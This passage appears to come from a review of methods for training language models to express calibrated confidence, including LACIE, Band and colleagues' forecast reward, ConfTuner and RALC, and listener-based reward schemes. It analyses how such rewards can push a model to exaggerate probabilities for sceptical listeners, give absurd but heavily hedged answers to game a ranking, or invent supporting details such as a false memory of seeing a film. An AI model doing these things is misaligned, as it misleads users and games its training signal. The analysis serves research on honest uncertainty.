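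If the model can tell listeners apart, the same reward favours stating a different probability to each. With the same credence about the same train, the model would state 90% to the halfway listener and 63% to the one who overreacts.

### Persuading a judge who underreacts

The halfway listener hears a number without knowing how the speaker chose it. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, study a listener who is ideal except that she moves only a fraction α of the way from her prior to the posterior given by Bayes' rule.

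Calling a piece of evidence "90%" instead of "70%" has no effect on this listener, because she knows what evidence lies behind each message. The speaker has to give her better evidence. Take the judge who starts at 0.3 and convicts at 0.5. She now convicts only if the test result would have taken a Bayesian judge to

0.3 + (0.5 − 0.3)/α

so a prosecutor who wants convictions must choose a test that flags fewer innocent people. The last column below counts the cases in which she reaches the right verdict, and the top row extends the formula to a judge who overreacts.

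| How far the judge moves (α) | Bayesian belief needed to convict | Convictions per 100 | Innocent people convicted | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.43 | 69 | 39 | 61 |
| 1 (Bayes' rule) | 0.50 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 43 | 13 | 87 |
| 0.29 | 1 | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Less than 0.29 | No evidence is enough | 0 | 0 | 70 |

Up to a point, a judge who is slow to change her mind gets better verdicts, because the prosecutor must disclose more to persuade her. If she is slower still, she acquits everyone whatever the evidence.

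Pan and colleagues prove that persuasion never leaves an underreacting listener worse off than no persuasion. Her biased belief always lies between her prior and the correct belief. If a judge who underreacts switches to convicting, the correct belief would justify convicting even more strongly, so her only mistakes are failing to switch when she should. This result doesn't extend to the judge who overreacts, who gets 61 verdicts right, fewer than if she had heard nothing.

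The speaker doesn't need to know α in advance, because it can learn it from the listener's decisions over many cases. If the test is a little stronger than necessary, the prosecutor loses a few convictions, but if it is a little too weak, a "guilty" result no longer leads to any. The best method therefore starts with a strong test and weakens it in small steps until the listener stops convicting. Pan and colleagues show that this method's total loss, compared with knowing α from the start, grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of cases, and that no method can do better in general. A system that talks to the same user every day could therefore learn how much it can exaggerate while losing very little along the way.

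Training on varied listeners seems to make models more persuasive. Cheng and colleagues trained small models to argue cases from the Old Bailey records. Models trained on simulated listeners with a range of biases moved beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than those trained only on Bayesian listeners, even when the listener was GPT-5-mini, a larger model.

### Listeners who learn to discount

In Pan and colleagues' model, the listener's bias stays fixed while the speaker learns, but real listeners learn too. Li and Steyvers gave each participant 50 rounds. In each round, the participant watched coloured dots for one second, saw which colour the AI thought had more dots and how confident it was, and judged whether the AI was right. They then saw whether their judgement was correct. The two colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do well only by learning what the AI's confidence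 meant. The AI was right half of the time.

One group saw an overconfident AI and accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds. In the last ten, they accepted only 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones. By the end, according to a fitted curve, they treated a stated 66% as even odds. They lost trust after the AI's mistakes faster than they regained it after its successes. Groups with an underconfident or ordinary AI improved by similar amounts.

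Another group saw an AI that gave high confidence to wrong answers and low confidence to right ones. Participants' accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% never learned the pattern well, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. People evidently find a reversed code much harder to learn than an inflated one, although in theory a speaker and a listener can share a reversed code as easily as a literal one.

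Suppose a model learns to double its distance from 0.5 for halfway listeners, and those listeners then track its results as carefully as the participants did. They learn that "90%" means 0.7, so their discount is now correct and the exaggeration does no further harm to that belief. But the model states every credence of 0.75 or more as "100%". If these credences are evenly spread, the listener can only treat "100%" as their average, 0.875. A traveller who needs a probability of at least 0.9 to wait for the last train would never wait, even when the model's credence was 0.99.

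Listeners who learned to discount an overconfident model's probabilities may keep doing so after it is replaced, which could make the next model's honest probabilities less useful. If they have learned to halve each probability's distance from 50%, they will hear an honest 70% as 60%. Rewarding the new model for the accuracy of these listeners' beliefs would again favour exaggeration.

Outside the laboratory, people may learn much more slowly. Li and Steyvers showed participants the result immediately after every round, and made right and wrong answers differ so much in confidence that a perfect observer would have judged 97% of them correctly. A traveller who asks about one train a month gets far less practice.

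### Is it dishonest to compensate for the listener?

Suppose a model's credence is 70%, but it states 90% because the listener will then believe 70%. The false statement gives the listener the right belief, so by Sobel's distinction the model has lied without deceiving anyone. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on whether the speaker uses a word or a number.

There is a good case for compensation. People ask questions to learn something, and they learn more from the adjusted answer. A speaker who says 70%, knowing the listener will believe 60%, knowingly leaves them with a wrong belief, and it would be odd to call that the more honest choice just because the statement was accurate.

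People who express probabilities in words often have to consider their audience. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on how people express doubt to each other. In the studies it covers, people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. They also took the word to mean a higher chance when it described deafness than when it described insomnia, though the two conditions were equally common. Speakers also hedge out of politeness, especially towards a boss or a teacher, and listeners allow for this. A doctor who wants a patient to believe the chance of something is about 40% has to consider how that patient will hear the phrase. A translator choosing a Japanese hedge for an English one does the same, and few people would call either of them dishonest.

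A number is different because it has a public meaning. "90%" means that nine out of ten claims like this one are true, so a listener can keep a record of the model's numbers and check them. They can also forward the answer to a friend who takes numbers literally, compare it with another forecast, or use it to decide whether to stay for dinner. All of these uses go wrong if the model has adjusted the number to suit how one person interprets probabilities. Its record would also look just like that of an overconfident model. Two travellers who heard 90% and 63% about the same train would reasonably conclude that the model had misled at least one of them.

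A model that compensates for a listener's discount also overrides caution that may be well founded. The halfway listener may have read that chatbots are overconfident, or may remember hearing that the line was closed for repairs. Suppose the model meets an unfamiliar kind of question and has a credence of 0.9 in answers that are right 70% of the time. Confidence-trained models show errors of about this size on such questions. If the model states 90%, the halfway listener ends up at 0.7, which matches the answers' actual accuracy. If it has learned to cancel the discount and states 100%, the listener ends up at 0.75, which is too high.

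Another test of an adjustment is whether it still works after the speaker explains it. A doctor can say "by 'possible' I mean about 40%", and the patient will understand the word better. But a chatbot might say 90% when its credence is 70%, because a listener who starts at 50% will move only halfway to the stated number. If it explains this, the listener learns its real credence and, if they still move only halfway, ends up at 60%. The exaggeration works only while the listener doesn't know about it, which is a good reason to call it dishonest even when its effect is benign.

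The distinction between words and numbers isn't perfectly sharp. Ulmer and colleagues note that people hear multiples of five as approximate, so saying 50% for 52% is usually fine, while saying 52% for 50% suggests precision the speaker doesn't have. This allows for rounding by a few points, but not for saying 90% when the estimate is 70%. Some professions also have standard scales that fix what "likely" or "possible" means. Using those words differently for a particular reader is then open to the same objections as adjusting a number.

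Speakers can also help a listener who discounts what they say without changing the number. They can explain that 70% means three such trains in ten don't run, or give the listener something to check, as the piece descriptions did in the puzzle experiment. A reply that states 70% and links to the timetable gives a traveller who moves only halfway towards that number a reason to move further. Not everyone will follow the link, though. In the medical study, even the participants who saw no uncertainty scores clicked a link on only 56% of questions.

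## Training against a simulated listener

Rewarding a model for what its listener believes requires a listener for every reply, and reinforcement learning uses many thousands of replies. People are too slow and expensive for this, so two methods from 2024 use another language model as the listener. Band and colleagues reward the speaker when the simulated listener gives the right answer a high probability. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) favours replies that lead the listener to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Both groups then tested their models on real people.

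### Scoring a reader's forecast

Band and colleagues wanted to calibrate whole paragraphs, which can contain many claims made with different degrees of confidence. They judged a paragraph by the forecasts a reader makes from it about related questions, so whether a paragraph is calibrated can depend on who reads it. Readers with calibrated forecasts can work out in advance the average loss from their decisions.

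The training questions came from TriviaQA. A language model turned each one into a request for a paragraph on the topic. The speaker, Llama 2 7B, received only the request, so it had to write something useful to a reader without having the reader's exact question.

The first stage, summary distillation, teaches the speaker to express confidence at all. The untrained model writes several paragraphs in response to the same request. Claude 2, an Anthropic model, merges them into one and adds confidence statements based on how often each claim appears. If nine paragraphs in ten name the same band, the summary might name it with 90% confidence. The speaker then learns to write such summaries directly. Nobody checks the claims against the facts at this stage, so the confidence reflects only how consistently the model repeats itself. Researchers use the same agreement between samples to measure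 sincerity.

The second stage is reinforcement learning with a simulated listener, which Band and colleagues call a surrogate reader. One small model in the surrogate lists every answer the paragraph suggests to the question, and a second gives each answer a probability. Both learned by imitating another language model's forecasts. The speaker's reward is the logarithm of the probability the surrogate gives the right answer.

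Unlike a Brier score on the stated confidence alone, this reward gives the speaker no reason to answer wrongly on purpose. If the speaker gave an impossible departure time for the last train, the reader would assign almost no probability to the real time, and the reward would be very low. The speaker does best by mentioning every plausible answer and dividing the probability honestly among them.

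But the surrogate estimates each answer's probability separately, so the probabilities needn't add up to 1. Suppose the model gives 23:10 a credence of 0.7 and 23:40 a credence of 0.3. An honest paragraph earns an average of 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 = −0.61. A paragraph that somehow made the surrogate give both times 100% would earn 0, the maximum, whichever was right. Band and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty:

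reward = ln(probability of the right answer) − λ × |1 − sum of all the probabilities|

In the example the sum is 2, so the penalty is λ. With λ = 0.5, the contradictory paragraph would receive a reward of −0.5, which is still higher than the honest paragraph's. Band and colleagues prove that the reward is strictly proper whenever λ is above 1.

Another penalty limits how far the speaker's text can drift from what the distilled model would have written. Without it, the speaker might find odd phrases that raise the surrogate's forecast but mean nothing to a person.

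### How much the forecast reward added

Band and colleagues compared their model with a copy of Llama 2 7B trained by reinforcement learning to answer correctly, with no instruction to express confidence. The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) for a reader's forecasts in the first four rows and for individual claims in biographies in the last. The models hadn't trained on biographies.

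| Test | Trained for correctness | Summary distillation only | Distillation and forecast reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, simulated reader | 63.3%, 0.37 | 61.0%, 0.17 | 64.7%, 0.11 |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6%, 0.40 | 57.4%, 0.16 | 60.1%, 0.12 |
| Science exam questions, simulated reader | 56.1%, 0.44 | 54.9%, 0.31 | 56.9%, 0.21 |
| Biomedical questions, simulated reader | 38.0%, 0.62 | 38.5%, 0.39 | 38.9%, 0.34 |
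| Biographies, claim by claim | 39.9%, 0.60 | 44.5%, 0.30 | 46.8%, 0.27 |

The first comparison makes the method look better than it should. In every row, the correctness-trained model's ECE equals its error rate, as happens when the reader takes every statement as certain. Almost any sensible hedging would have lowered that ECE.

The middle column is a fairer baseline, because that model also expresses confidence. On TriviaQA with the simulated reader, distillation alone accounts for about three quarters of the total fall in ECE. The forecast reward contributes the rest and also raises accuracy by nearly four percentage points. The pattern is similar with human readers, but the 95% confidence intervals for the two models' ECEs overlap slightly.

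The reward matters more on science questions, where it accounts for almost half of the improvement. Band and colleagues also tested the merged summaries. The untrained model wrote eight paragraphs on each test question, and Claude 2 combined them. On TriviaQA, these summaries gave the simulated reader about the same ECE as the fully trained model. On science questions, their ECE was 0.30, compared with 0.21 for the trained model. Confidence based on agreement between samples was too high on this unfamiliar material, and scoring forecasts against the truth partly corrected it.

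GPT-4 did well on TriviaQA without extra training. Band and colleagues only showed it eight examples of hedged summaries, and readers' forecasts from its paragraphs had an ECE of 0.12, with 80% accuracy. On the science questions, the ECE was 0.23, slightly worse than the small trained model's.

Claude 2 splits each biography into claims and assigns each a probability based on its wording, using a list of how people interpret common phrases. This tests something different, since no reader makes a forecast about the biographies. One biography of a racing-car designer includes a 75% chance that he worked for certain teams and a statement that the author is "uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland". Accuracy rose partly because the hedging models made vaguer claims, which are easier to get right.

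Band and colleagues acknowledge that many of the trained model's confidence statements are plain percentages. The surrogate and the human readers mainly have to copy these numbers, so their beliefs almost match the stated probabilities, and the forecast reward works much like a logarithmic score on those probabilities. The experiment therefore shows that the method can calibrate long texts, but it barely tests the case where the two rewards diverge. That case would arise if future models adapted ambiguous phrases to particular groups of readers, as Band and colleagues suggest they could.

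### A listener who accepts or rejects

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues were more interested in tone. A model can sound sure of itself by giving a number, but also by writing with authority or adding a personal story. One of their untrained models supported an answer about a film by claiming to remember seeing it in the cinema. They wanted to train all these signals together, without listing them in advance.

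Mistral-7B, a small open model, wrote ten answers to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions. Another copy played the listener, with a prompt to "pretend you know nothing about the world" and to accept any answer that sounded confident.

The listener had trouble ignoring its own knowledge and tended to accept answers it would have given itself. The researchers therefore replaced the answer with a placeholder before showing the listener the reply. For example, the listener could see that the speaker was "100% sure" who wrote *Paradise Lost*, but not which writer the speaker had named.

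The listener's output is a probability of accepting the answer. The researchers counted anything above 0.66, the median for the training replies, as an acceptance, and ranked the possible outcomes:

1. The listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. These count as equally good.
2. The listener rejects a right answer.
3. The listener accepts a wrong answer.

Each of the 13,785 training examples was a pair of replies to the same question, one ranked above the other. The speaker was trained on these with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the higher-ranked reply relative to the lower-ranked one.

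### Why the ranking rewards a verdict

The ranking determines when the speaker should seek acceptance, but not how much confidence it should convey. If the three ranks have illustrative values of 1, 0 and −1, and the speaker's credence in its answer is p, then the average value of acceptance is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and the average value of rejection is 1 − p.

| Credence | Value if the listener accepts | Value if the listener rejects | Better outcome |
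|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.40 | 0.70 | Rejection |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Rejection |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Acceptance |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | Acceptance |

The two are equal at p = 2/3. Above that, the speaker should sound confident enough for the listener to accept, and below it, doubtful enough for the listener to reject. The speaker has no reason to sound surer at 0.95 than at 0.70. The traveller, who should wait for the train only if the probability is above 0.75, would get bad advice at 0.70.

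DPO uses only the order of the outcomes, so the exact threshold depends on the values one assigns to them, but any values in this order put the threshold above one half. If the outcomes are worth 1, m and w, from best to worst, acceptance is better when the odds p/(1 − p) exceed (1 − w)/(1 − m), which is greater than 1 because w is less than m. The ranking is therefore cautious, as Stengel-Eskin and colleagues intended, though they note that some applications might need a different balance.

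The ranking also has a loophole that the forecast reward doesn't. A wrong answer that the listener rejects ranks as high as a right answer that it accepts, so a speaker could always reach the top rank by giving absurd answers and hedging them heavily. Tan and colleagues showed that models can learn to do this from rewards with the same flaw. LACIE's models don't seem to have learned it, perhaps because their training pairs came from a fixed set of ordinary attempts. When they gave an answer, they were about as accurate as before training.

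### What the accept-or-reject training changed

The researchers trained three speakers of different sizes and tested them on new TriviaQA questions with the same Mistral listener. They compared each speaker with its untrained version and with a copy trained to prefer right answers, regardless of whether the listener accepted them. They calculated AUROC and ECE from the listener's probability of accepting an answer. The ECE weights every confidence group equally and excludes abstentions.

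| Speaker | Training | AUROC | ECE | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 0.54 | 0.15 | 1% |
| | Correctness | 0.58 | 0.16 | 9% |
| | LACIE | 0.74 | 0.12 | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 0.57 | 0.19 | 13% |
| | Correctness | 0.63 | 0.24 | 10% |
| | LACIE | 0.72 | 0.12 | 35% |
| Llama 3 70B | None | 0.53 | 0.27 | 13% |
| | Correctness | 0.65 | 0.21 | 12% |
| | LACIE | 0.80 | 0.14 | 33% |

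Before LACIE training, the listener could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones based on the speakers' replies. Afterwards, it could do so fairly well. Calibration improved less for Mistral, as one might expect from training that rewards a verdict. LACIE's advantage over correctness training also shrank in one model, the chat version of Llama 3 8B, which had already been trained to follow instructions. LACIE reached an AUROC of 0.72 on that model, and correctness training reached 0.71.

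Abstention rose sharply even though no training example included it. The trained Mistral model mostly declined questions it would probably have got wrong. The untrained version had answered 33% of those correctly, compared with 62% of the rest. Accuracy over all questions fell from 55% to 45% because the model no longer got credit for lucky guesses. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 60%, compared with 59% before training.

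The change carried over to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit popular misconceptions. Automated judges rated 27% of the Mistral model's answers truthful before either type of training, 39% after correctness training and 55% after LACIE. The share rated informative fell from 99% to 90%, because a reply such as "I don't know" is truthful but uninformative. Abstention probably explains some of the gain in truthfulness, but the gain is about three times the loss of informativeness.

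The researchers also labelled replies to a sample of 100 questions by hand, without knowing which model had written each one. The LACIE model hedged more when it was wrong, and gave more details and sounded more authoritative when it was right. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, the untrained model answered "December" and wrote that it remembered reading about this at school. The trained model gave "Confidence: 100%" and the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that people may find this tone annoying.

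The extra detail is a bigger concern than the tone. During training, a program checks the final answer and the listener judges how sure the reply sounds, but neither checks the supporting details. If an invented memory makes a right answer more convincing, the reply that includes it ranks higher. This could teach a model to give false reasons for right answers, although the incentive is weaker than the one that led the trained prosecutors to fabricate evidence, because it applies only when the model is fairly sure that its answer is right.

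### The test with five people

For the human test, the researchers used 100 questions, half of which the untrained Mistral model had answered correctly. Five people recruited online played a trivia game in which they decided whether to accept each answer from a "teammate", which was the model. The researchers dropped any answer that a participant already knew, which left 79 replies from the untrained model and 78 from the trained one.

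| Model | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31 | 6 | 32 | 10 |
| LACIE | 30 | 7 | 17 | 24 |

After training, people accepted 17 wrong answers instead of 32, and almost as many right ones as before. Participants earned one point for a right verdict, lost one for accepting a wrong answer and lost half a point for rejecting a right one. On these replies, the untrained model's readers would have scored 6 points in total and the trained model's readers 33.5. Training against a listener that could judge only confidence made the replies more useful to people.

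The result with people is encouraging because the simulated tests used the same listener as the training, so the speaker could have learned to exploit quirks of that listener that people don't have. But the human test had only five participants and compared LACIE only with the untrained model. Correctness training also improved the simulated listener's judgements, and the participants never saw replies from a model trained that way. The human test therefore can't separate the effect of the listener from the effect of learning which answers are right.

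Both studies also made their readers unusually dependent on the model. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues excluded people who knew the answer, and Band and colleagues told readers to ignore what they knew. These choices make sense for measuring what the words alone convey, but prior knowledge is one of the main reasons a real reader might discount a chatbot's claim. Neither study trained a speaker against a listener who moves only halfway from their own view toward the model's, so neither shows whether a model would learn to exaggerate for such a person.

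### Later uses of simulated listeners

Some researchers have since tested whether results with one simulated listener hold for others. *Reliable Decision Making via Calibration Oriented Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) trains a system that finds documents to support a simulated user's decisions. When the researchers replaced the user with two other models, Phi-4 and a version of DeepSeek, the system still led to better accuracy and calibration than the alternatives. This suggests the benefit wasn't specific to one model, though all the users were language models.

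Training with several listeners at once is another way to avoid dependence on any one of them. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) cuts the speaker's written reasoning short, passes it to a group of other models, and rewards the speaker when they can follow it. The method needs a separate round of training to recover accuracy, but the listeners add no computation after training. The same approach could in principle be used to train stated confidence, with listeners that discount it by different amounts.

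The developer also has to choose whether the listener keeps learning. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) rewards a speaker according to how well a listener can answer questions from its summaries. Only the speaker learns, which helps keep words close to their ordinary meanings, but a listener that doesn't learn can't learn to recognize exaggeration.

### Calibrated text without a listener

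Like Band and colleagues, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) aim to calibrate long texts, but their method, *LoVeC*, doesn't use a simulated reader. They argue that confidence expressed in prose is hard to process and evaluate systematically, so their model instead rates its confidence from 0 to 10 after every sentence. A fact-checking model estimates how accurate the sentence is, and the reward is a logarithmic score on the confidence rating, much as in *Rewarding Doubt*.

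This design requires fact-checking every sentence, while Band and colleagues need only one question with a known answer for each paragraph. It also brings back the danger of deliberate failure, because training can change the sentences as well as the numbers. A trivially true sentence rated 10 scores as well as an important true sentence rated 10, and so does a plainly false sentence rated 0. Zhang and colleagues add other rewards, including one for informativeness, to maintain the quality of the text.

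Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, separate the number from the wording. Their speaker learns to attach a number to each sentence. The main reward is for matching the number to how consistently the speaker repeats the claim across samples, with smaller rewards for accuracy and agreement with the facts. The speaker also predicts how well its numbers match its consistency, and training gives extra weight to good replies for which this prediction is accurate.

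A second model then rewrites the text, turning each number into a suitable hedge. A developer can adjust the hedges for a new audience without retraining the speaker. Human evaluators preferred this text to the strongest alternative's an average of 96% of the time for qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. But these are judgements of style, and readers can like a hedge without inferring the intended probability from it.

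*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses that problem by representing each phrase as a spread of probabilities that readers might take from it, rather than a single average. Like the previous method, it adjusts the wording after the speaker has written its answer. Both methods use the listener in the translation step instead of the reward, so mistaken assumptions about how people read hedges can distort the wording but can't train the speaker to give a false number.

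### Comparing the listener with a score on the number

Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of training by applying LACIE to the same three models that they used for ConfTuner, which applies a Brier score to the stated percentage. They used HotpotQA to train with both methods, and the results below are averages over HotpotQA and four other question sets. The rows marked "percentages" give results for stated numbers, and those marked "labels" give results for whether the models could use "high", "medium" and "low" to separate right answers from wrong ones.

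| Model | Measure | Untrained | LACIE | ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | ECE, percentages | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| | AUROC, percentages | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| | AUROC, labels | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Qwen | ECE, percentages | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| | AUROC, percentages | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| | AUROC, labels | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Ministral | ECE, percentages | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
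| | AUROC, percentages | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| | AUROC, labels | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.66 |

ConfTuner clearly outperformed LACIE, with a lower ECE in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and question set and a higher AUROC for percentages in 14. LACIE also needed far more data, with ten answers to each of 10,000 questions, compared with 2,000 examples for ConfTuner.

LACIE's smaller effect on ECE makes sense, since its ranking doesn't reward the speaker for distinguishing 70% from 95%. On the training dataset, LACIE separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as ConfTuner for two of the three models. For Llama, LACIE's AUROC was 0.72 and ConfTuner's was 0.74, but their ECEs were 0.30 and 0.04.

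The test favours ConfTuner because it scores the numbers that ConfTuner trains. LACIE trains everything that affects the listener's impression, including tone and detail, and a percentage alone captures little of that. The results for labels are harder to explain by this bias, because LACIE is supposed to improve how models express confidence in words, yet two of its three models used the labels less well than their untrained versions did. However, choosing a label from a fixed list is quite different from writing a reply that a person will interpret correctly.

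Li and colleagues blame LACIE's reliance on another model's judgement of which replies sound confident. The comparison can't confirm this, because the two methods also use different training algorithms and differ in whether they reward a degree of confidence or a yes-or-no verdict. Band and colleagues' method would be a closer match for ConfTuner, since it scores the listener's exact probability with a proper scoring rule. A study comparing those two could show both models' replies to the same people and measure what those people came to believe. Li and colleagues measured the models' stated confidence but not its effect on people's beliefs.

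## Reward schemes that combine the two

A developer can reward a model both for stating an accurate probability and for leaving its listener with an accurate belief. The simplest way is to add the two scores, but if the listener misreads probabilities, each score is highest for a different stated probability. Other designs avoid this conflict by using one part of the reply to state the probability and another to inform the listener.

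### Adding the two scores

Suppose the training reward gives a weight of w to the Brier score of the stated number q, and a weight of 1 − w to the Brier score of the listener's belief b. If the model's credence is p, its expected loss is

w(q − p)² + (1 − w)(b − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term is the same whatever the model says. Take the halfway listener, who starts at 0.5 and moves halfway to the stated number. Let c be the distance of the credence from 0.5, and x the distance of the stated number from 0.5. The listener's belief is then x/2 from 0.5, and the part of the loss that the model can change is

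w(x − c)² + (1 − w)(x/2 − c)²

This is lowest where its slope is zero:

2w(x − c) + (1 − w)(x/2 − c) = 0

Solving for x gives

x = c × 2(1 + w)/(1 + 3w)

For a credence of 0.7, the best numbers are these:

| Weight on the report score (w) | Best distance from 0.5, relative to the credence | Number stated | Listener's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 times | 90% | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 1.43 times | 79% | 0.64 |
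| 0.5 | 1.20 times | 74% | 0.62 |
| 0.75 | 1.08 times | 72% | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 1.03 times | 71% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.00 times | 70% | 0.60 |

The exaggeration shrinks quickly as w grows, but it disappears only at w = 1. Raising the number from the honest 70% to 71% adds 0.0001 to the report's expected loss. It also moves the listener's belief from 0.600 to 0.605, which cuts the expected loss on that belief by about 0.001. So a small exaggeration lowers the combined loss unless the listener's belief has almost no weight.

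The 74% in the middle of the table is also the best number for an audience split evenly between halfway listeners and people who take numbers literally. This is because the report score equals the listener-accuracy reward for a literal listener, so adding the report score to the reward is like adding literal readers to the audience. If the real listener overreacts, moving one and a half times as far as the number does, then with the same even split the model should understate its probability and say 65%.

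Including the report score also preserves more of the differences between high credences. When only the halfway listener's belief counts, the model states 100% for every credence of 0.75 or more. When the report and the listener's belief have equal weight, it states 100% only for credences above about 0.92.

An influence reward conflicts more sharply with the report score. If the second part of the reward is (1 − w)b, the model maximizes its expected reward with the halfway listener by stating p + (1 − w)/(4w), capped at 100%. With equal weights, this adds 25 percentage points, so a model with a credence of 70% states 95%. With w = 0.9, it adds about 3 points.

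### A listener who knows about the penalty

These calculations assume a listener who never adapts. *Costly miscalibration* (Guo and Shmaya, 2021) studies one who understands the speaker's incentives. An online platform makes a forecast about each product, and a customer decides whether to buy. The platform wants a sale whatever the product is like. The customer sees the forecast but not the algorithm behind it. The platform's penalty is λ times its miscalibration, the average gap between what it forecasts and what turns out to be true. λ reflects how much a bad record would damage the platform's reputation.

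The property site Redfin defined a "hot home" as one with at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. Guo and Shmaya tracked 2,150 hot homes around Chicago in 2018 and found that 53.1% received an accepted offer in that time, below the 70% minimum.

A courtroom example shows the effect of λ. The prosecutor's expert states 50% for 60 defendants out of 100, including all 30 who are guilty, and 0% for the rest. Stating 50% for one more innocent defendant would add 0.01 to the conviction rate and 0.005 to the calibration error. If λ is at least 2, the penalty at least cancels the gain, so the judge can safely convict whenever she hears "50%". If λ is lower, the expert would gain by saying it more often. The judge can remove this incentive by convicting on only a fraction λ/2 of these reports, which loses her nothing because at 50% she is indifferent between the verdicts. The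 expert then gets 30 convictions instead of 60 if λ = 1, and none if there is no penalty.

A weak penalty can also change the forecasts. In one of Guo and Shmaya's examples, 30 of 80 products are good and worth 1 to the customer, 40 are poor and worth −1, and 10 are bad and worth −2. The table compares full disclosure with the platform's best policies.

| | Weak penalty (λ = 1) | Strong penalty (λ = 2 or more) | Full disclosure |
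|---|---|---|---|
| Products recommended | 30 good, 10 poor, 10 bad | 30 good, 30 poor | 30 good |
| Products not recommended | 30 poor | 10 poor, 10 bad | 40 poor, 10 bad |
| Recommended products that the customer buys | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Sales | 40 | 60 | 30 |
| Customer's total gain | 0 | 0 | 30 |

With the weak penalty, the platform says its recommended products are 60% likely to be good, rather than 50%, and the others are certain to be poor. These forecasts are further apart than under the strong penalty, so secretly moving a product from one group to the other causes 60% more miscalibration. This makes cheating less attractive and the forecasts easier to believe. The customer still has to forgo some purchases to remove the platform's remaining temptation to cheat.

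With the strong penalty, the platform sells as much as it would if it could commit to a policy in advance. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the customer gains nothing from them. A heavier penalty helps the platform because it gives the customer a reason to trust forecasts that the platform has designed to sell. The penalty doesn't make the platform say which of the 60 recommended products are good, so penalizing miscalibration doesn't remove selective disclosure. The calibration test in Jain and Perchet's model had the same weakness.

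Stricter calibration is not always better for the listener. Feng and Tang, who limit the calibration error instead of penalizing it, construct a case in which the listener does better with a limit somewhat above zero than with a limit of zero.

Even with a strong penalty, there is still an equilibrium in which the customer ignores every forecast. Guo and Shmaya argue against it with the case of a customer who unexpectedly hears a very favourable forecast. The platform would have faced a large penalty for making that forecast falsely, so the customer should conclude that it is probably close to the truth.

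The shape of the penalty also matters. So far it has grown in proportion to the error, but Guo and Shmaya also try one that, like the Brier score, is almost zero for small errors. With this penalty, the speaker overstates at any finite λ, for the same reason that the weighted sum rewards exaggeration at any w below 1. The speaker labels a group of products that are good half the time "82%" when λ is 1, "70%" when λ is 2 and "55%" when λ is 10. The customer expects this and buys anyway. Guo and Shmaya see the same pattern in Redfin's hot homes, though ordinary forecasting errors could also explain that gap.

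### Charging for withheld detail

A proper score penalises withholding information as well as miscalibration. Suppose the developer subtracts λ times the full Brier loss from the reward of the court's expert, and the judge knows the expert's policy. The persuasive policy gets a conviction rate of 0.6 with a Brier loss of 0.15, so its expected reward is 0.6 − 0.15λ. Full disclosure gets a conviction rate of 0.3 with no loss. When λ is above 2, full disclosure is the expert's best policy.

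A Brier penalty starts to favour telling the judge everything at about the weight where a miscalibration penalty gives the expert its full persuasive power. The difference arises because the Brier loss includes a term for remaining uncertainty, which a miscalibration penalty leaves out. Guo and Shmaya make a related comparison with older models of lying, in which the speaker must name a definite state of the world. In those models the speaker can avoid the penalty only by revealing all it knows, so high penalties lead to full disclosure.

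This solution works so well because the expert knows who is guilty. Suppose instead that the expert is unsure and the judge takes its numbers literally. Raising a credence of p to a stated 50% adds λ(0.5 − p)² to the penalty but earns a reward of 1 for the conviction. The expert should do this whenever p is below 0.5 by less than 1/√λ. Even with λ = 100, it would state 50% for every defendant whose probability of guilt it puts between 40% and 50%. A larger λ narrows this range but never eliminates it. The penalties that Wei and colleagues added to their prosecutors' reward had a similar weakness, since a forbidden tactic still increased the total reward if it persuaded the juror enough.

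### Scoring the number, then choosing the words

Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration (RALC), a three-step method from Yeh and colleagues, avoids the conflict by using the outcome to set the probability and a model of readers to choose the words.

1. It estimates the model's confidence in an answer. The most reliable estimate came from sampling 20 answers and counting how many had the same meaning as the most common one.
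2. It corrects this number with a simple curve that has two adjustable parameters. The researchers fitted the curve to answers already marked right or wrong.
3. It looks up hedges that convey the corrected number, and another model rewrites the answer using them.

The hedges come from a list that the researchers built in advance. A language model inserted each hedge into unverifiable statements, and three small models then rated how confident each statement sounded. The statements were unverifiable so that knowledge of the facts wouldn't affect the ratings.

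Only the two-parameter curve depends on the outcomes. RALC doesn't use reinforcement learning, so the model isn't rewarded for exaggerating the number to a sceptical audience.

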